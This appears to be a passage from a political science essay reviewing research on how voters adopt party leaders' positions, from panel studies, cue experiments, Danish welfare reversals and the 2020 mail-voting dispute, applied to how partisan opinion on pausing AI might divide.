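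The 50% in the example is also about the highest share that Lenz found in two interviews. A dispute over AI would need unusually heavy coverage to exceed it. Trump is better known than most politicians, which may help on the Republican side, but people can know who he is without knowing what he thinks about a pause.

Lenz found that voters adopted politicians' positions on specific policies once they learned them, even when they knew little or nothing about the politicians' broader ideology. A Republican could therefore follow Trump on pausing AI without connecting it to any general belief about regulation or business. A pause doesn't fit neatly into the usual argument between left and right, so opinion would presumably take much longer to divide by party if voters had to work out for themselves which side it belonged to.

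### Judging results instead of policies

Lenz found that voters judge politicians as well as following them. People became or remained supporters when they thought a politician had performed well, for example by strengthening the economy or winning a war. They also rewarded politicians who seemed honest. His economic cases include the slump of 1980, when Carter lost to Ronald Reagan, and the boom of 1996, when Bill Clinton beat Bob Dole. He said in a 2012 interview that how well off people were about six months before an election predicted their votes better than how they had fared over four years.

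Voting on policy is harder than voting on performance. As Lenz describes it, a voter has to learn about the policy, form an opinion, find out where the candidate stands and then decide whether that is a reason to support or oppose him. Judging performance can be as simple as noticing that times are bad. But party loyalty also affects these judgments. In the 2012 poll, almost 80% of respondents who wanted abortion always to be legal approved of Obama's handling of the economy, compared with 11% of those who wanted it never to be legal. A fair test therefore has to measure views of performance, like views of policy, before votes change.

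Voters could come to judge politicians on their performance on AI as well as on their policy. A Republican who adopted Trump's opposition to a pause might still blame him if she lost her job to AI. The Republican Party could then lose votes over AI even as its remaining supporters became more firmly opposed to a pause.

### People who leave their party

Some people who disagree with their party move away from it. Levendusky studied voters whose opinion on an issue clashed with the position of their party's leaders, such as Republicans who supported abortion rights, and checked two years later whether they had changed their opinion, their party, or both. The table combines his categories for people who changed one and people who changed both.

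| Issue, 1992–94 | Opinion moved toward the party | Party loyalty moved toward the opinion | Neither moved | Conflict grew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government services and spending | 53% | 14% | 5% | 29% |
| Guaranteed jobs | 52% | 11% | 10% | 26% |
| Defense spending | 46% | 12% | 15% | 26% |
| Aid to minorities | 44% | 14% | 20% | 22% |
| Job discrimination against gay people (1992–96) | 35% | 23% | 15% | 26% |
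| Abortion | 25% | 24% | 30% | 21% |

On every issue except abortion, people changed their opinion to match their party more often than they changed their party loyalty to match their opinion. On abortion, the two were about equally common. A change in party loyalty here can be as small as a strong Republican becoming a weaker one, so few of these people had joined the other party. Among people whose ideology and party came into line between 1994 and 1996, 75% changed only how liberal or conservative they called themselves, 9% changed only their party, and 16% changed both. Levendusky found that white southerners, who are known for having left the Democrats, were not significantly more or less likely than other voters to align the two by changing party between 1992 and 1994.

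The table probably exaggerates how much people followed their party. It includes only people whose first answer clashed with their party's position, and some of those answers were careless or undecided. People who gave such answers would tend to move back toward their party at the next interview even if they had heard nothing from its leaders. The surveys Zaller examined showed that opinion on government services is especially unstable. The large share of people whose conflict with their party grew is another sign of random movement.

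Levendusky explains the abortion result by how settled people's views were. In 1992, less than 1% of respondents didn't know what they thought about abortion, compared with 10% for defense spending and 15% for government services. That seems plausible, but steadier answers would also reduce the random drift toward the party. So we can't tell from the contrast with abortion how much of the movement on the other issues was real.

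School busing in the 1970s is a similar case. The Democratic platform of 1972 supported integrating schools by sending children to schools outside their neighborhoods, yet 71% of Democrats in that year's survey gave the answer most opposed to busing. Among Democrats who disagreed with the platform, the largest group continued to disagree with it. But many southern Democratic leaders also opposed busing, so these voters could disagree with the platform and still agree with some of their party's leaders.

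Carsey and Layman (2006), in *Changing Sides or Changing Minds?*, argue that party and opinion influence each other, in a direction that depends on the person. Among people who know that the parties differ on an issue, those who consider it important may change their party, and the others change their opinion instead. People who don't know of any difference have no reason to do either. Carsey and Layman found support for this in the 1992–96 panel on abortion, government services and help for African Americans.

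Both routes therefore depend on voters learning where the parties stand. For an AI pause, the people most likely to leave their party would be Republicans who consider AI a grave danger, know that Trump opposes a pause, and care more about this than about whatever else keeps them in the party. There may not be many of them, and some voters who care a great deal about AI could stay in a party that disagreed with them because they hadn't noticed the disagreement.

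Voters who switch parties over a pause also widen the party gap, but probably not by much. If 60 of every 100 Republicans favored a pause and 5 of those 60 became Democrats, support among the remaining Republicans would fall to about 58% (55 of 95). Support among Democrats would rise by about 2 points if the parties had started out the same size and with the same views. The resulting gap of about 4 points is small compared with what could result from voters adopting their leaders' positions, even though losing one voter in twenty over a single issue would be a serious defeat for a party.

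### Later tests

The most direct challenge to Lenz comes from Matthews (2017). In *Issue Priming Revisited*, he points out that Lenz's analyses largely exclude anyone who didn't name a major party as their choice in one or more of the interviews. These people include undecided voters, whom a campaign might be expected to influence most. When Matthews added them back, using data from six national elections, he found clear evidence of priming. Lenz's result may therefore hold mainly for people who had already chosen a party. They are still most of the people who matter for the party gap on AI, but undecided voters could widen the gap by choosing a party partly because of its position on a pause.

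Michael Tesler's *Priming Predispositions and Changing Policy Positions* (2014) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. Tesler argues that when people have firm opinions on an issue, publicity about it usually leads them to give those opinions more weight in judging politicians. When their opinions are less settled, publicity leads them to change those opinions to fit their existing leanings. This matches Levendusky's contrast between abortion and government spending. Most people have had much less time to form firm opinions on an AI pause than on abortion, so on Tesler's account, following party leaders should be the more common response.

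François Gélineau's *Do Quebeckers Follow the Leader?* uses a much larger panel, of more than 50,000 people, from Quebec's 2012 and 2014 elections. It finds that people's party preferences affected their policy positions, as Lenz had argued. It adds that the effect can depend on how important an issue is to the person, which is close to Carsey and Layman's argument. The data came from Vote Compass, an online tool that compares users' opinions with the parties' positions. Its users chose to take part and may have learned from it where the parties stood, so following a party was probably easier for them than for ordinary voters.

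If people take positions from their party, voters who switch parties should also move toward their new party's positions afterwards. Guntermann (2019) tested this in *Do Voters Change Their Policy Preferences When They Change Parties?*, using a Canadian panel from 2004 to 2011, when the centrist Liberals were losing support, partly because of a scandal. Compared with Liberal voters who stayed, the 143 who had switched to the Conservatives later moved right by about a fifth of an item on a nine-question policy scale. The 83 who had switched to the left-leaning New Democrats showed no clear movement, but the group was too small to rule out a shift of the same size.

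The paper is an early conference draft, and the Conservative result is barely statistically significant. Much of that result came from new Conservatives resisting a general move to the left. Still, it shows how the two routes could work together. At the election when they switched, the new Conservatives were already more than half an item to the right of the Liberals who stayed. Their opinions may have helped them choose the party, and the party may then have moved their opinions further. Republicans who left their party over an AI pause might likewise later adopt other Democratic positions.

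Panels can show what changed first, but something else could still have caused both changes. Experiments can rule that out. Alan Gerber and his co-authors told some voters that they needed to register with a party to vote in its primary, where the party picks its candidates. These voters were more likely to join a party than those in a comparison group, and their loyalty to it grew stronger. They also moved toward that party in their votes and their opinions of well-known politicians. The experiment therefore shows that party loyalty can change other political views, though it measured views about politicians and not about policies.

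Researchers still argue over the book. *Follow the (ISSUE) Leader?* (2019), a re-examination in *Public Opinion Quarterly*, calls Lenz's design original and his conclusions provocative, and notes that others have criticized his work. His claim that voters rarely choose politicians for their policies now looks too strong, mainly because of Matthews's results. The later panels mostly support the claim that matters more for an AI pause, that many people adopt their preferred leader's position once they learn it.

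Lenz himself has found an exception in primaries. *Voter Learning in State Primary Elections* (Hirano, Lenz and colleagues, 2015) found that voters learned about the candidates' ideology during primary campaigns and that this affected how they voted. All the candidates in a primary belong to the same party, so voters can't use party loyalty to choose between them. If the candidates in a Republican primary disagreed about pausing AI, Republican voters who favored a pause could act on that opinion without voting for a Democrat.

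## How much a party cue moves opinion, and why

In a real campaign, voters learn a leader's position along with arguments, advertisements and news, so even a panel survey can't easily show how much the position alone changed their minds. Researchers can measure this with an experiment in which they randomly assign people to two groups. They ask one group about a policy, and tell the other where a party or its leader stands before asking the same question. Because the assignment is random, the difference between the groups' answers measures the effect of the cue.

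Because Trump had spoken on both sides of many issues, the political scientists Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope could tell some people that he backed a liberal policy, such as a higher minimum wage, and tell others that he backed the conservative alternative (*Does Party Trump Ideology?*, 2019). Republicans tended to move toward the position they were told he held. Those most willing to follow him were strong Republicans, people who approved of him, people who knew little about politics, and people who called themselves conservative, whom one would expect to resist a liberal policy. If conservatives follow Trump in either direction, Republican opposition to an AI pause would depend more on his position than on conservative principle, and he could reverse it by changing his mind.

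Zaller's model suggests that people who know little about politics often miss their leaders' messages, but in this experiment the researchers gave everyone the cue. Most party cue experiments do the same, so they measure how a cue affects people who receive it, but not how many people would receive it outside the experiment.

### Letters from real legislators

People who know they are in a study may read and answer more carefully than usual. Broockman and Butler (2017), in *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes*, avoided this problem by working with eight Democratic state legislators in one Midwestern state. The legislators wrote to constituents on official letterhead, and the researchers randomly assigned the letters. They had already surveyed these voters by phone, so each letter could take a position its recipient opposed or had no opinion about. About a week after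 the letters arrived, interviewers called again for what seemed to be an unrelated survey.

The first study involved one legislator and 1,146 voters, half of whom were sent a letter from him. Among the 395 voters whom the interviewers reached again, the letter raised agreement with the legislator by 6.5 percentage points (margin of error about 6 points). More than half of those sent a letter remembered getting mail from him that year, compared with 20% of the others. If the letter affected only the extra 30% or so who noticed it, it won over roughly a fifth of them.

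The second study covered seven more legislators, 17 issues and about 1,100 voters. One group got a letter describing only the legislator's background and services. A second group's letter added a position with hardly any justification, for example that a state pension plan would help many residents and their families. A third group's letter gave the same position with several sentences of argument. Broockman and Butler scored disagreement as 0, uncertainty as 0.5 and agreement as 1. The letter with little justification moved opinion by 0.039 toward the legislator's position. The letter with more argument moved it by 0.022, which could be due to chance.

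The difference between the two letters could also be due to chance, so the arguments probably did no harm. But there is no sign that they helped, and some recipients may not have read them. The brief letter cut disagreement by about 7 points and raised agreement by 4.5, so some opponents became unsure rather than supportive.

The second study also gives a rough estimate of how many people adopt a legislator's position once they learn it. On average, the two kinds of letter raised the share of voters who could correctly state the legislator's position by about 12 points, and agreement with it by about 4. If the letters worked only by teaching people the position, about a third of those who learned it adopted it. The earlier hypothetical example also assumed a third, but this estimate is uncertain because neither letter's effect on agreement was statistically significant.

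Legislators seemed to lose no approval by disagreeing with their constituents. Voters who received a letter stating a position they opposed rated their legislator no lower than voters who received a letter without a position, and the data rule out a drop of more than about 3% of the approval scale. This fits Lenz's finding that voters seldom punish a politician over policy. However, a letter about a state pension plan is a mild test, because no opponent was attacking the legislator over it.

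The letters also went to registered voters of any party, so the study measures how much people follow their own state legislator, whether or not they share a party. Few people know much about their state legislator, so a cue from Trump would presumably move his supporters more than a legislator's letter would.

### When the parties look far apart

A party cue may also influence opinion more when the parties are further apart. James Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus tested this in *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation* (2013), with experiments on oil and gas drilling and on the DREAM Act, an immigration bill. They told some people that the parties were far apart and others that they were fairly close, and varied the strength of each side's arguments. People tended to favor the side with the stronger argument when the parties seemed close, but when the parties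 seemed far apart, they tended to follow their own party even if its argument was weaker, and they felt more confident in their opinions.

A safety argument for an AI pause that persuades Republicans while the parties' positions are vague may therefore fail with the same people after their leaders have firmly taken opposite sides.

### Differences between issues

To compare experiments, researchers often express an effect as a share of the answer scale. Moving one step on a five-point scale is a shift of 25%, because the ends are four steps apart. *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (John Bullock, 2011) reviews earlier experiments and reports average effects from 3% to 43% of the scale.

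Some of that range comes from differences in the people studied and in how researchers worded and delivered the cues, but much of it comes from the choice of issue. In *Estimating the Between-Issue Variation in Party Elite Cue Effects*, Tappin (2023) combined data from earlier research with a new experiment on 34 American policy issues. Cue effects plausibly varied between one-third and two-thirds as much across issues as they did across published studies.

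A precise estimate for immigration or taxes is therefore only a rough guide to an AI pause. An average over many issues is a safer guide than the result for any one issue, and experiments on AI policy are better still. In Barber and Pope's later panel study, *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*, cues were less likely to move people on issues they considered important.

### How long the effect lasts

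In most experiments, people answer the policy question moments after seeing the cue. If the effect disappears within minutes, it won't matter much in an election. Tappin and Hewitt, in *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment*, asked people again three days later.

The researchers recruited about 850 American adults online in January 2021, and 773 completed both surveys. The questions covered a sales tax on online purchases, pensions for retired government workers, a congressional audit of the Federal Reserve, foreign aid, and single-payer health care, in which the government insures everyone. For each issue, the researchers randomly chose whether a person saw the positions of Trump and Barack Obama, with their pictures. The two men always took opposite sides, much as party leaders would in a split over AI.

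The cue initially moved people about half a point toward their own side's leader on a seven-point scale, or 8% of its range. The study's appendix, *Estimating the persistence of party cue influence in a survey experiment*, gives the effect as 0.27 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. Three days later, the effect was 0.13 standard deviations. An estimated 48% of the effect survived, but the interval runs from 10% to 84%, so how quickly it fades is very uncertain.

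Tappin and Hewitt tested whether the effect lasted only because people remembered their first answer and repeated it. They showed half the participants the cues but did not ask their opinion until the second survey. The effect was no smaller in that group, so the cue itself seems to have had a lasting influence.

If opinion on an issue follows a bell curve and a party's voters are evenly split on a policy, the initial shift of 0.27 standard deviations changes support by about 11 percentage points, and the shift of 0.13 after three days changes it by about 5. When Democrats and Republicans move equally in opposite directions, the party gap grows by twice as much, or about 21 points at first and 10 after three days.

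The effect on a typical issue is probably smaller, because the researchers picked five issues on which earlier work had found at least moderate effects. The participants were also more educated and more Democratic than the country as a whole, although experiments on such samples often give similar results to experiments on national samples.

In a second test, Alexander Coppock repeated an experiment that Stephen Nicholson had run with cues from politicians of the 2008 campaign. The cues initially moved opinion by about 0.13 standard deviations, but no effect remained ten days later. The effect of cues may fade between the third day and the tenth, or small effects may fade faster than large ones. The legislators' letters still had some effect about a week after they arrived, but an official letter at home is probably easier to remember than a line in a survey.

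The effect of information on opinion seems to last longer than the effect of a party cue. Tappin and Hewitt cite experiments in which newspaper opinion pieces kept about half their initial effect for up to a month. But people have to read an opinion piece, whereas a party cue can reach them in a headline or a few seconds of video.

Repetition could make up for the fading. Suppose each cue moves opinion by 0.27 standard deviations and half of the accumulated effect disappears every three days. If someone hears the cue every three days, the total effect will eventually vary between 0.54 just after each cue and 0.27 just before the next. This probably overstates the effect of repetition, because a cue someone already knows is likely to do less the tenth time. The calculation still suggests that a single speech by Trump against a pause would have little effect on the polls two weeks later, while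 a position he repeated all year could have a lasting effect at least as large as its first-day effect.

### Voters who already know the cue

Experiments can also make cues look weaker than they are. If people already know their party's position and have adjusted their opinion, hearing that position again in a survey changes little. Researchers call this earlier exposure pretreatment.

Suppose a cue moves support by 10 points among people who haven't heard it, and the effect lasts. If 20% of a party's voters already know the cue, an experiment will show an effect of 8 points. If 80% know it, the experiment will show only 2 points, even though the cue has already moved support among the party's voters by 8 points outside the experiment.

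In *Assessing the Influence of Political Parties on Public Opinion*, Slothuus (2015) tested this with two experiments in Denmark. Both used cases where a party had taken a position most voters didn't expect, so he could compare familiar and unfamiliar cues on the same policy without deceiving anyone.

In 2006, interviewers asked 1,919 Danes whether the government should spend more to reduce carbon dioxide emissions. Some heard that the Social Democrats or the Red-Green Alliance, two left-of-center parties with green reputations, supported the idea. These cues had almost no effect. Others heard that the Conservatives supported it, which was true but surprising. That cue raised support among center-right voters by 15% of the scale. The increase was 23% among the more politically aware of these voters and 8% among the less aware, though the 8% could be due to chance.

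The second experiment, in June 2010, was about a proposal that all Danes should work an extra hour a week. The Social Democrats and a left-wing ally had launched it a few weeks earlier, and news outlets had covered it heavily. Among people who saw no cue, 93% correctly linked it to the center-left. Telling people that the Social Democrats supported it made little difference overall. But few voters had noticed that the center-right Liberal party also wanted people to work more, and being told this raised support among center-right voters by 9% of the scale.

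Even without a cue, center-right voters supported the extra hour less than center-left voters did, by about 20% of the scale. Slothuus attributes this gap to the news coverage, since people on the right have no obvious reason to value hard work less. An experiment that tested only the Social Democrats' cue would have missed almost all of the coverage's influence.

Pretreatment is a convincing explanation, but a surprising cue also gives voters information beyond the party's position. When a Conservative party backs green spending, it suggests that both sides now agree or that the problem has become urgent. Politically aware center-left voters also became more supportive, by 10% of the scale, though the Conservatives weren't their party. The 15% shift may therefore overstate how much an ordinary cue moves people who haven't heard it.

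Laboratory experiments tend to overstate the effect of a party cue on a new issue, but can greatly understate it on an old, well-publicized one. When an issue is new, few people outside the experiment know the cue, while every participant is told it and the effect is measured before it fades. When an issue is old, participants may have changed their minds in response to the cue before the experiment began, which is known as pretreatment. Trump's opposition to slowing AI down was already public in 2026, so an experiment that told Republicans about it would miss any effect it had already had on them.

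### Three explanations for following

Researchers have offered three main explanations of why people follow a cue.

One reason voters follow party cues is that it saves effort. Few people have time to study policy, so a voter who has usually agreed with a party can treat its endorsement of a policy as a sign that she would agree with the policy too. Psychologists call a rule of thumb like this a heuristic.

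The second explanation is that people use the cue to infer what the policy contains. A Republican who hears that Democrats want to pause AI may assume that the plan includes a large new agency and high taxes, and reject it for that reason. The cue has changed what she thinks the policy is, but she may be judging it by the same values as before.

The third explanation is group loyalty. People like to side with their own party against the other, and they find reasons afterwards. A loyal voter might support her party's position on an AI pause even if she knew exactly what the pause involved and would have opposed that position without the party label.

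The three explanations differ over what should happen when people learn more about the policy, or think harder about it.

| Explanation | More facts about the policy | More effort spent thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Cue weakens | Cue weakens |
| Inference about content | Cue weakens if the facts cover what people would otherwise guess | Little change, because thinking doesn't supply missing facts |
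| Group loyalty | Little change | Little change, or a stronger cue as people find more reasons to agree |

### More facts or more thought

The best-known evidence for loyalty is Cohen's *Party Over Policy* (2003). Students read about a generous or a strict welfare program and learned which party supported it. Their attitudes depended almost entirely on their own party's position, which outweighed both the program's content and their own ideology, even when they thought carefully about the program. They denied that their party had influenced them but believed that it influenced other people, so asking voters why they hold a view won't establish whether they took it from their party.

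Cohen's fourth study supports the second explanation as well. The party's position changed both what people assumed about the facts of the policy and what they thought it meant morally. Loyalty may have made them willing to see the policy more favorably, but they still seem to have needed to see it that way to support it.

In Bullock's own two experiments, by contrast, people read fairly full descriptions of a policy along with the party cues, and the content affected their attitudes at least as much as the cues did. He argued that people in ordinary life rarely see even a modest description of a policy. If so, cues may dominate in practice partly because people have little else to go on. Cohen's students also had a description, so information doesn't always weaken a cue this much, but his results came only from students judging one kind of policy.

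Comparing informed people with uninformed people can't show how information changes the effect of a party cue, because people who know more also tend to be more partisan and more interested in politics. In *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, Tappin and McKay (2026) tested policy information and effortful thinking in two large experiments on American adults. Information weakened the effect of the party cue, but thinking harder on its own did not.

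The usual shortcut explanation doesn't easily explain this result, because people who follow a party to save effort should follow it less when they do think hard. The result also counts against pure loyalty, because facts shouldn't weaken that. The inference explanation fits best. Someone who thinks hard about an AI pause but knows nothing about the plan still has to guess what it contains, and their party's position is one of the few clues they have.

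The evidence isn't decisive, though. Getting people to think harder in a survey is difficult, and a stronger push might have had an effect. People may also use policy details for different purposes, some to make an informed choice and others to find new signs of what their own group supports, according to *Policy over party*, a summary from the research funder NOMIS Foundation. A Republican who learns that a pause would create a federal regulator might oppose it because she dislikes regulators, or because she knows that Republicans usually do. The information would weaken Trump's cue in both cases, but in the second she would still be following her party.

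*What's in a Cue?* provides more direct evidence for inference. In six experiments in the United States and Denmark, a party cue alone led people to draw conclusions about a policy's contents and immediate consequences.

If people use cues to fill in what they don't know, cues should matter most when a policy's name tells people little about it. Chong and Mullinix, in *Information and Issue Constraints on Party Cues*, found that information has the most impact on policies whose ideological direction is unclear without details. In an example from an LSE blog article (2019), Democrats would follow their party to either side of a choice between a sales tax and an income tax, until they learned that sales taxes fall more heavily on the poor. The party then had less freedom to choose a side without losing their support.

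An AI pause is also hard to place on a left-right scale, so party cues could have a large effect on opinion about it, but so could a short explanation of what would stop, for how long, and whether other countries would stop too. A campaign that wanted to keep Republican support would probably do better to explain those details than to urge people to think for themselves.

How much people follow their party also depends on what they learn about why it took its position. Robison's *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* reports three survey experiments in which people followed their party significantly less when they also read that lobbying by interest groups and campaign donors had shaped its position. This is easier to explain if people treat a cue as advice than if they simply want to be on their party's side, since they would trust advice less if somebody else had paid for it. Supporters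 of a pause could try to weaken Trump's cue by linking his position to AI companies, and opponents could likewise link support for a pause to whoever funds the campaign for it.

None of these experiments rules out loyalty. Facts and doubts weaken the effect of party cues but rarely eliminate it, and loyalty may well explain the rest. Inference is still the best-supported explanation for a new issue, because most voters have little besides the cue to go on.

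### Whether the other party's cues matter more

A cue from the other party might push people away from a policy. In Zaller's model, however, a person who rejects a message keeps her existing opinion. If cues can repel people, the gap between the parties could grow faster than the model predicts.

Nicholson's experiments in *Polarizing Cues* (2012) suggest that voters react more strongly to the other party's leaders than to their own. During the 2008 presidential campaign, he told people that Obama or John McCain supported a policy. An endorsement by their own party's candidate did little to persuade them, but an endorsement by the other party's candidate turned them against the policy. Similarly, President Bush's support failed to win over Republicans but turned Democrats against the policy. Party names had less effect than politicians' names, so people may have been reacting to a person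 they disliked.

Slothuus objects that pretreatment, meaning voters' exposure to party cues before the study, could explain why in-party cues seemed so weak. Nicholson used familiar issues on which the parties clearly differed and voters had largely taken their party's side already. Most Democrats supported the liberal policy whether or not they saw a cue, perhaps because they had learned their party's position long before.

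Pretreatment seems to explain why Nicholson found little persuasion, but it doesn't explain as well why he found so much repulsion. It should have hidden the effect of out-party cues too, because anyone who knew that Democrats favored a policy could easily guess that Republicans opposed it. The repulsion may occur because a disliked politician's name revives an old hostility each time people see it, even if they learn nothing new.

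The Danish experiments suggest that in-party cues move opinion more than out-party cues when both are new information to voters. The Liberals' surprising endorsement of longer working hours raised support among voters on the party's own side by 9% of the scale and lowered it among center-left voters by 5%. The Conservatives' endorsement of green spending did not reduce support among left-wing voters on average.

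Less aware voters reacted more strongly to the other side's cues than more aware voters did. When they read that the Social Democrats wanted longer working hours, support among less aware center-right voters fell by 17% of the scale, while support among the more aware didn't change. Only 40 of the less aware saw that cue, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Less aware center-left voters also turned somewhat against longer hours when they heard that the Liberals supported them, even though their own side had proposed the idea.

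The evidence doesn't show that either in-party or out-party cues are generally stronger. In-party cues have more effect when people don't already know their party's position, and out-party cues probably still have some effect once they do. A prominent Democrat's call for a pause could therefore reduce Republican support for it even before those voters heard from Trump, and Trump's opposition could raise support among Democrats who had no strong view. If both leaderships take sides, the combined effect matters most, which Tappin and Hewitt measured by showing both leaders' positions together.

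### Effect sizes for a later calculation

The 17-point gap in the earlier hypothetical example depends on the assumption that a third of the dissenters who learn their leaders' position adopt it. The same calculation works at any starting level of support, as long as both parties start at the same level and learn and switch at the same rates.

A third of dissenters switching is high for a single cue, though a long campaign of repeated cues might reach it. In the experiments, an 11-point shift in an evenly split party means that about a fifth of the dissenters switched, and a 5-point shift means that about a tenth did. If half of voters learned their leaders' position, these rates would produce a gap between the parties of about 11 points at first and 5 points three days later. The legislators' letters imply a rate of a fifth in the first study and a third in the second, both with wide margins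 of error.

The table lists effects in two units, and a dash means there is no figure in that unit. Changes in support that begin with "about" were converted from standard deviations, assuming an evenly split group. Brackets give 95% intervals where available. A positive number means opinion moved toward the position in the cue, or toward the person's own side when the cue gave both leaders' positions.

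| Cue | Time of measurement | Share of the answer scale | Change in support, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump and Obama on opposite sides of five issues (Tappin and Hewitt) | At once | 8% | about 11 (6 to 15) |
| The same cues | After 3 days | 4% | about 5 (2 to 8) |
| Coppock's repeat of Nicholson's experiment | At once | — | about 5 |
| The same cues | After 10 days | 0% | 0 |
| Letter from one state legislator (Broockman and Butler) | After about a week | 6% | 6.5 (1 to 12) |
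| Letters from seven legislators, brief reasons | After about a week | 4% | 4.5 (−1 to 10) |
| Letters from seven legislators, longer arguments | After about a week | 2% | 3.2 (−2 to 8) |
| Unexpected in-party cue on green spending (Slothuus) | At once | 15% | — |
| Unexpected in-party cue on working hours | At once | 9% | — |
| Unexpected out-party cue on working hours | At once | −5% | — |
| Range of average effects in Bullock's review | Varies | 3% to 43% | — |

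## How long sorting took in real cases

Unlike in most cue experiments, leaders in a real dispute repeat themselves for months, their opponents reply, and other events also move opinion. Polls taken before and after a split can show how much the party gap widened, but they give only an upper limit on how long that took. If the gap is 10 points wider in June than in April, the change took at most two months but could have taken a week.

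### Two sudden reversals in Denmark

The best evidence comes from Denmark. The 2008 financial crisis had left a large public deficit, and Rune Slothuus, who ran the Danish experiments described earlier, guessed that parties would soon want to cut welfare. According to Aarhus University's *When parties change their position, voters follow*, he asked a panel of voters about a range of possible cuts before any party had suggested them. The governing parties then unexpectedly proposed two of those cuts.

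On May 25, 2010, Denmark's center-right government of Liberals and Conservatives agreed with the Danish People's Party to cut the maximum period of unemployment benefits from four years to two. On January 1, 2011, the Liberal prime minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, proposed in his New Year's speech to abolish a popular early retirement scheme. The government had repeatedly denied planning either cut. The Social Democrats and two parties to their left attacked both proposals, and news outlets covered the arguments heavily.

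*Politiske partier som opinionsledere* (Slothuus, Petersen and Rathlev, 2012) reports six rounds of interviews. The first had 2,902 participants, of whom 1,024 completed all six. The researchers grouped people by the party they chose in the first round and kept them in that group throughout, so a group's support could not shift because voters changed party. The table gives the share of each group that supported each cut.

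| Interviews | Shorter benefits, government voters | Shorter benefits, left voters | Less early retirement, government voters | Less early retirement, left voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2010 | 57% | 11% | 57% | 26% |
| March–April 2010 | 57% | 14% | 59% | 29% |
| June 2010 | 74% | 15% | 67% | 34% |
| January 2011 | 67% | 15% | 84% | 29% |
| June 2011 | 68% | 12% | 78% | 24% |
| November 2011 | 74% | 15% | 79% | 30% |

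Among government voters, support for shorter benefits was flat until April, then jumped by 17 points. The June interviews began 15 days after the announcement, so most of the shift took under a month. The January interviews, which began four days after the prime minister's speech, also showed a 17-point jump on early retirement.

The timing is less certain for early retirement, because the interviews before and after the speech were seven months apart. Support for the idea among government voters had also risen by 10 points during the spring of 2010, before their leaders endorsed it, so some of the later 17-point rise might have happened without the speech.

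A better estimate subtracts the change that would have happened anyway. In *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World*, Slothuus and Bisgaard use five rounds of interviews to study the two reversals, comparing voters whose party changed its position with similar voters whose party did not. If worry about the deficit had made everyone more willing to accept cuts, both groups would have moved, and the comparison would subtract that movement. They find that a party's reversal shifted its voters by about 15 percentage points on both issues. Some went from opposing a cut to supporting it.

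The comparison assumes that the two groups' opinions would otherwise have changed alike, which may not be quite right, because a deficit might have made center-right voters more willing than others to accept welfare cuts. But the center-left Social Democrats had earlier moved their voters in the same direction without a crisis. When their new leader proposed trimming early retirement in 2005, opinion among the party's voters shifted about as much as in the later cases.

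Support rose by 21 points among Liberal voters and 11 among Conservative voters, which also suggests that the parties caused the change. The Conservatives had long said they would like to cut early retirement, so it was mainly the Liberals who reversed their position.

The Social Liberals had wanted shorter benefits for years and took no new position in 2010, yet support for this among their voters rose from 40% to 52% between April and June. The rise is not statistically significant. If it was real, the publicity may have taught some of these voters their party's position for the first time. Lenz found this process in his panels.

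These shifts are large compared with the experimental results. In April, 43% of government voters did not support shorter benefits, and the 17-point rise means that about two-fifths of them changed their minds. On early retirement, about half did. In the earlier hypothetical example, only one dissenter in six changes sides. The Danish figures include some people who were undecided and therefore easier to persuade. The panel's members were also more interested in politics than most Danes, though a telephone survey run at the same time suggested that this problem was limited.

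The shifts also lasted. Support for shorter benefits was still 74% among government voters in November 2011, more than 17 months after the announcement. In Tappin and Hewitt's experiment, by contrast, about half of the effect had faded after three days. The Danish parties kept defending their new positions, and parliament passed the benefit cut in December 2010, so voters had many reminders.

Slothuus and Bisgaard found only a few small differences among voters of the same party, although Zaller's model predicts a larger shift among the more politically aware. Perhaps the news was so prominent that almost everyone heard it.

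### Voting by mail in 2020

The closest American case is President Trump's campaign against voting by mail. On April 8, 2020, a few weeks into the COVID-19 pandemic, he urged Republicans to "fight very hard" against statewide mail voting, which he said invited fraud. The next month he threatened to withhold federal money from states that promoted it, according to the Associated Press' *Trump slams mail-in balloting promoted by his own campaign* (2020). Two Democratic senators had already introduced a bill to expand mail voting.

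Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania who searched decades of old polls told Penn Today that about a third of Americans used to support expanding mail voting, without a very large gap between the parties. The pandemic then raised support to about half of Republicans and at least three-quarters of Democrats.

The party gap on mail voting first opened while support was rising in both parties. In 2018, 19% of all adults wanted their state to vote entirely by mail, and the parties hardly differed. By mid-April 2020, 47% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans wanted this, according to *AP-NORC poll* (Riccardi and Fingerhut, 2020). Trump's attacks on mail voting may have held Republicans back, but Democrats may also have moved further because they were more afraid of the virus or because their own leaders were promoting mail voting.

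Republican support for voting by mail then fell. Lockhart, Hill and colleagues surveyed more than 5,600 eligible voters on April 8–10 and a new sample of similar size on June 11–13 (*America's electorate is increasingly polarized along partisan lines about voting by mail*, 2020). They asked about a national law that would let anyone vote by absentee ballot without giving a reason. Among people with an opinion, Democratic support fell from 87% to 85% and Republican support from 64% to about 52%. The gap between the parties grew by 10 points in nine weeks, with a margin of error of about 4 points.

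The parties also moved further apart on how people wanted to vote themselves. In April, 40% of Democrats and about 30% of Republicans preferred to vote by mail, and in June it was 45% and about 25%. The researchers ran a third survey in August and described it in Good Authority. By then half of Democrats but still only a quarter of Republicans wanted to vote by mail, so the gap had grown from 10 points to 25 in four months. The gap over the law was 33 points in August, almost the same as in June, so all of its measured growth came in the first two months.

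Pew Research Center has asked a similar question about early and absentee voting for longer. The figures below, from *Republicans, Democrats continue to differ sharply on voting access* (Daniller 2026), show the share who say any voter should be able to vote early or absentee without documenting a reason.

| Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | 83% | 57% | 26 points |
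| June 2020 | 83% | 44% | 39 points |
| April 2021 | 84% | 38% | 46 points |
| May 2024 | 82% | 37% | 45 points |
| April 2026 | 81% | 34% | 47 points |

Almost all of the change came from Republicans. The gap grew by 20 points from 2018 to April 2021, then by only one more over the next five years, although Trump kept attacking mail voting. Most of the people who were going to follow him on this had apparently done so within a year. PBS News' *How Trump's mail voting claims are affecting voters* (September 2026) reported a poll in which his claims seemed to persuade his loyal supporters and almost nobody else.

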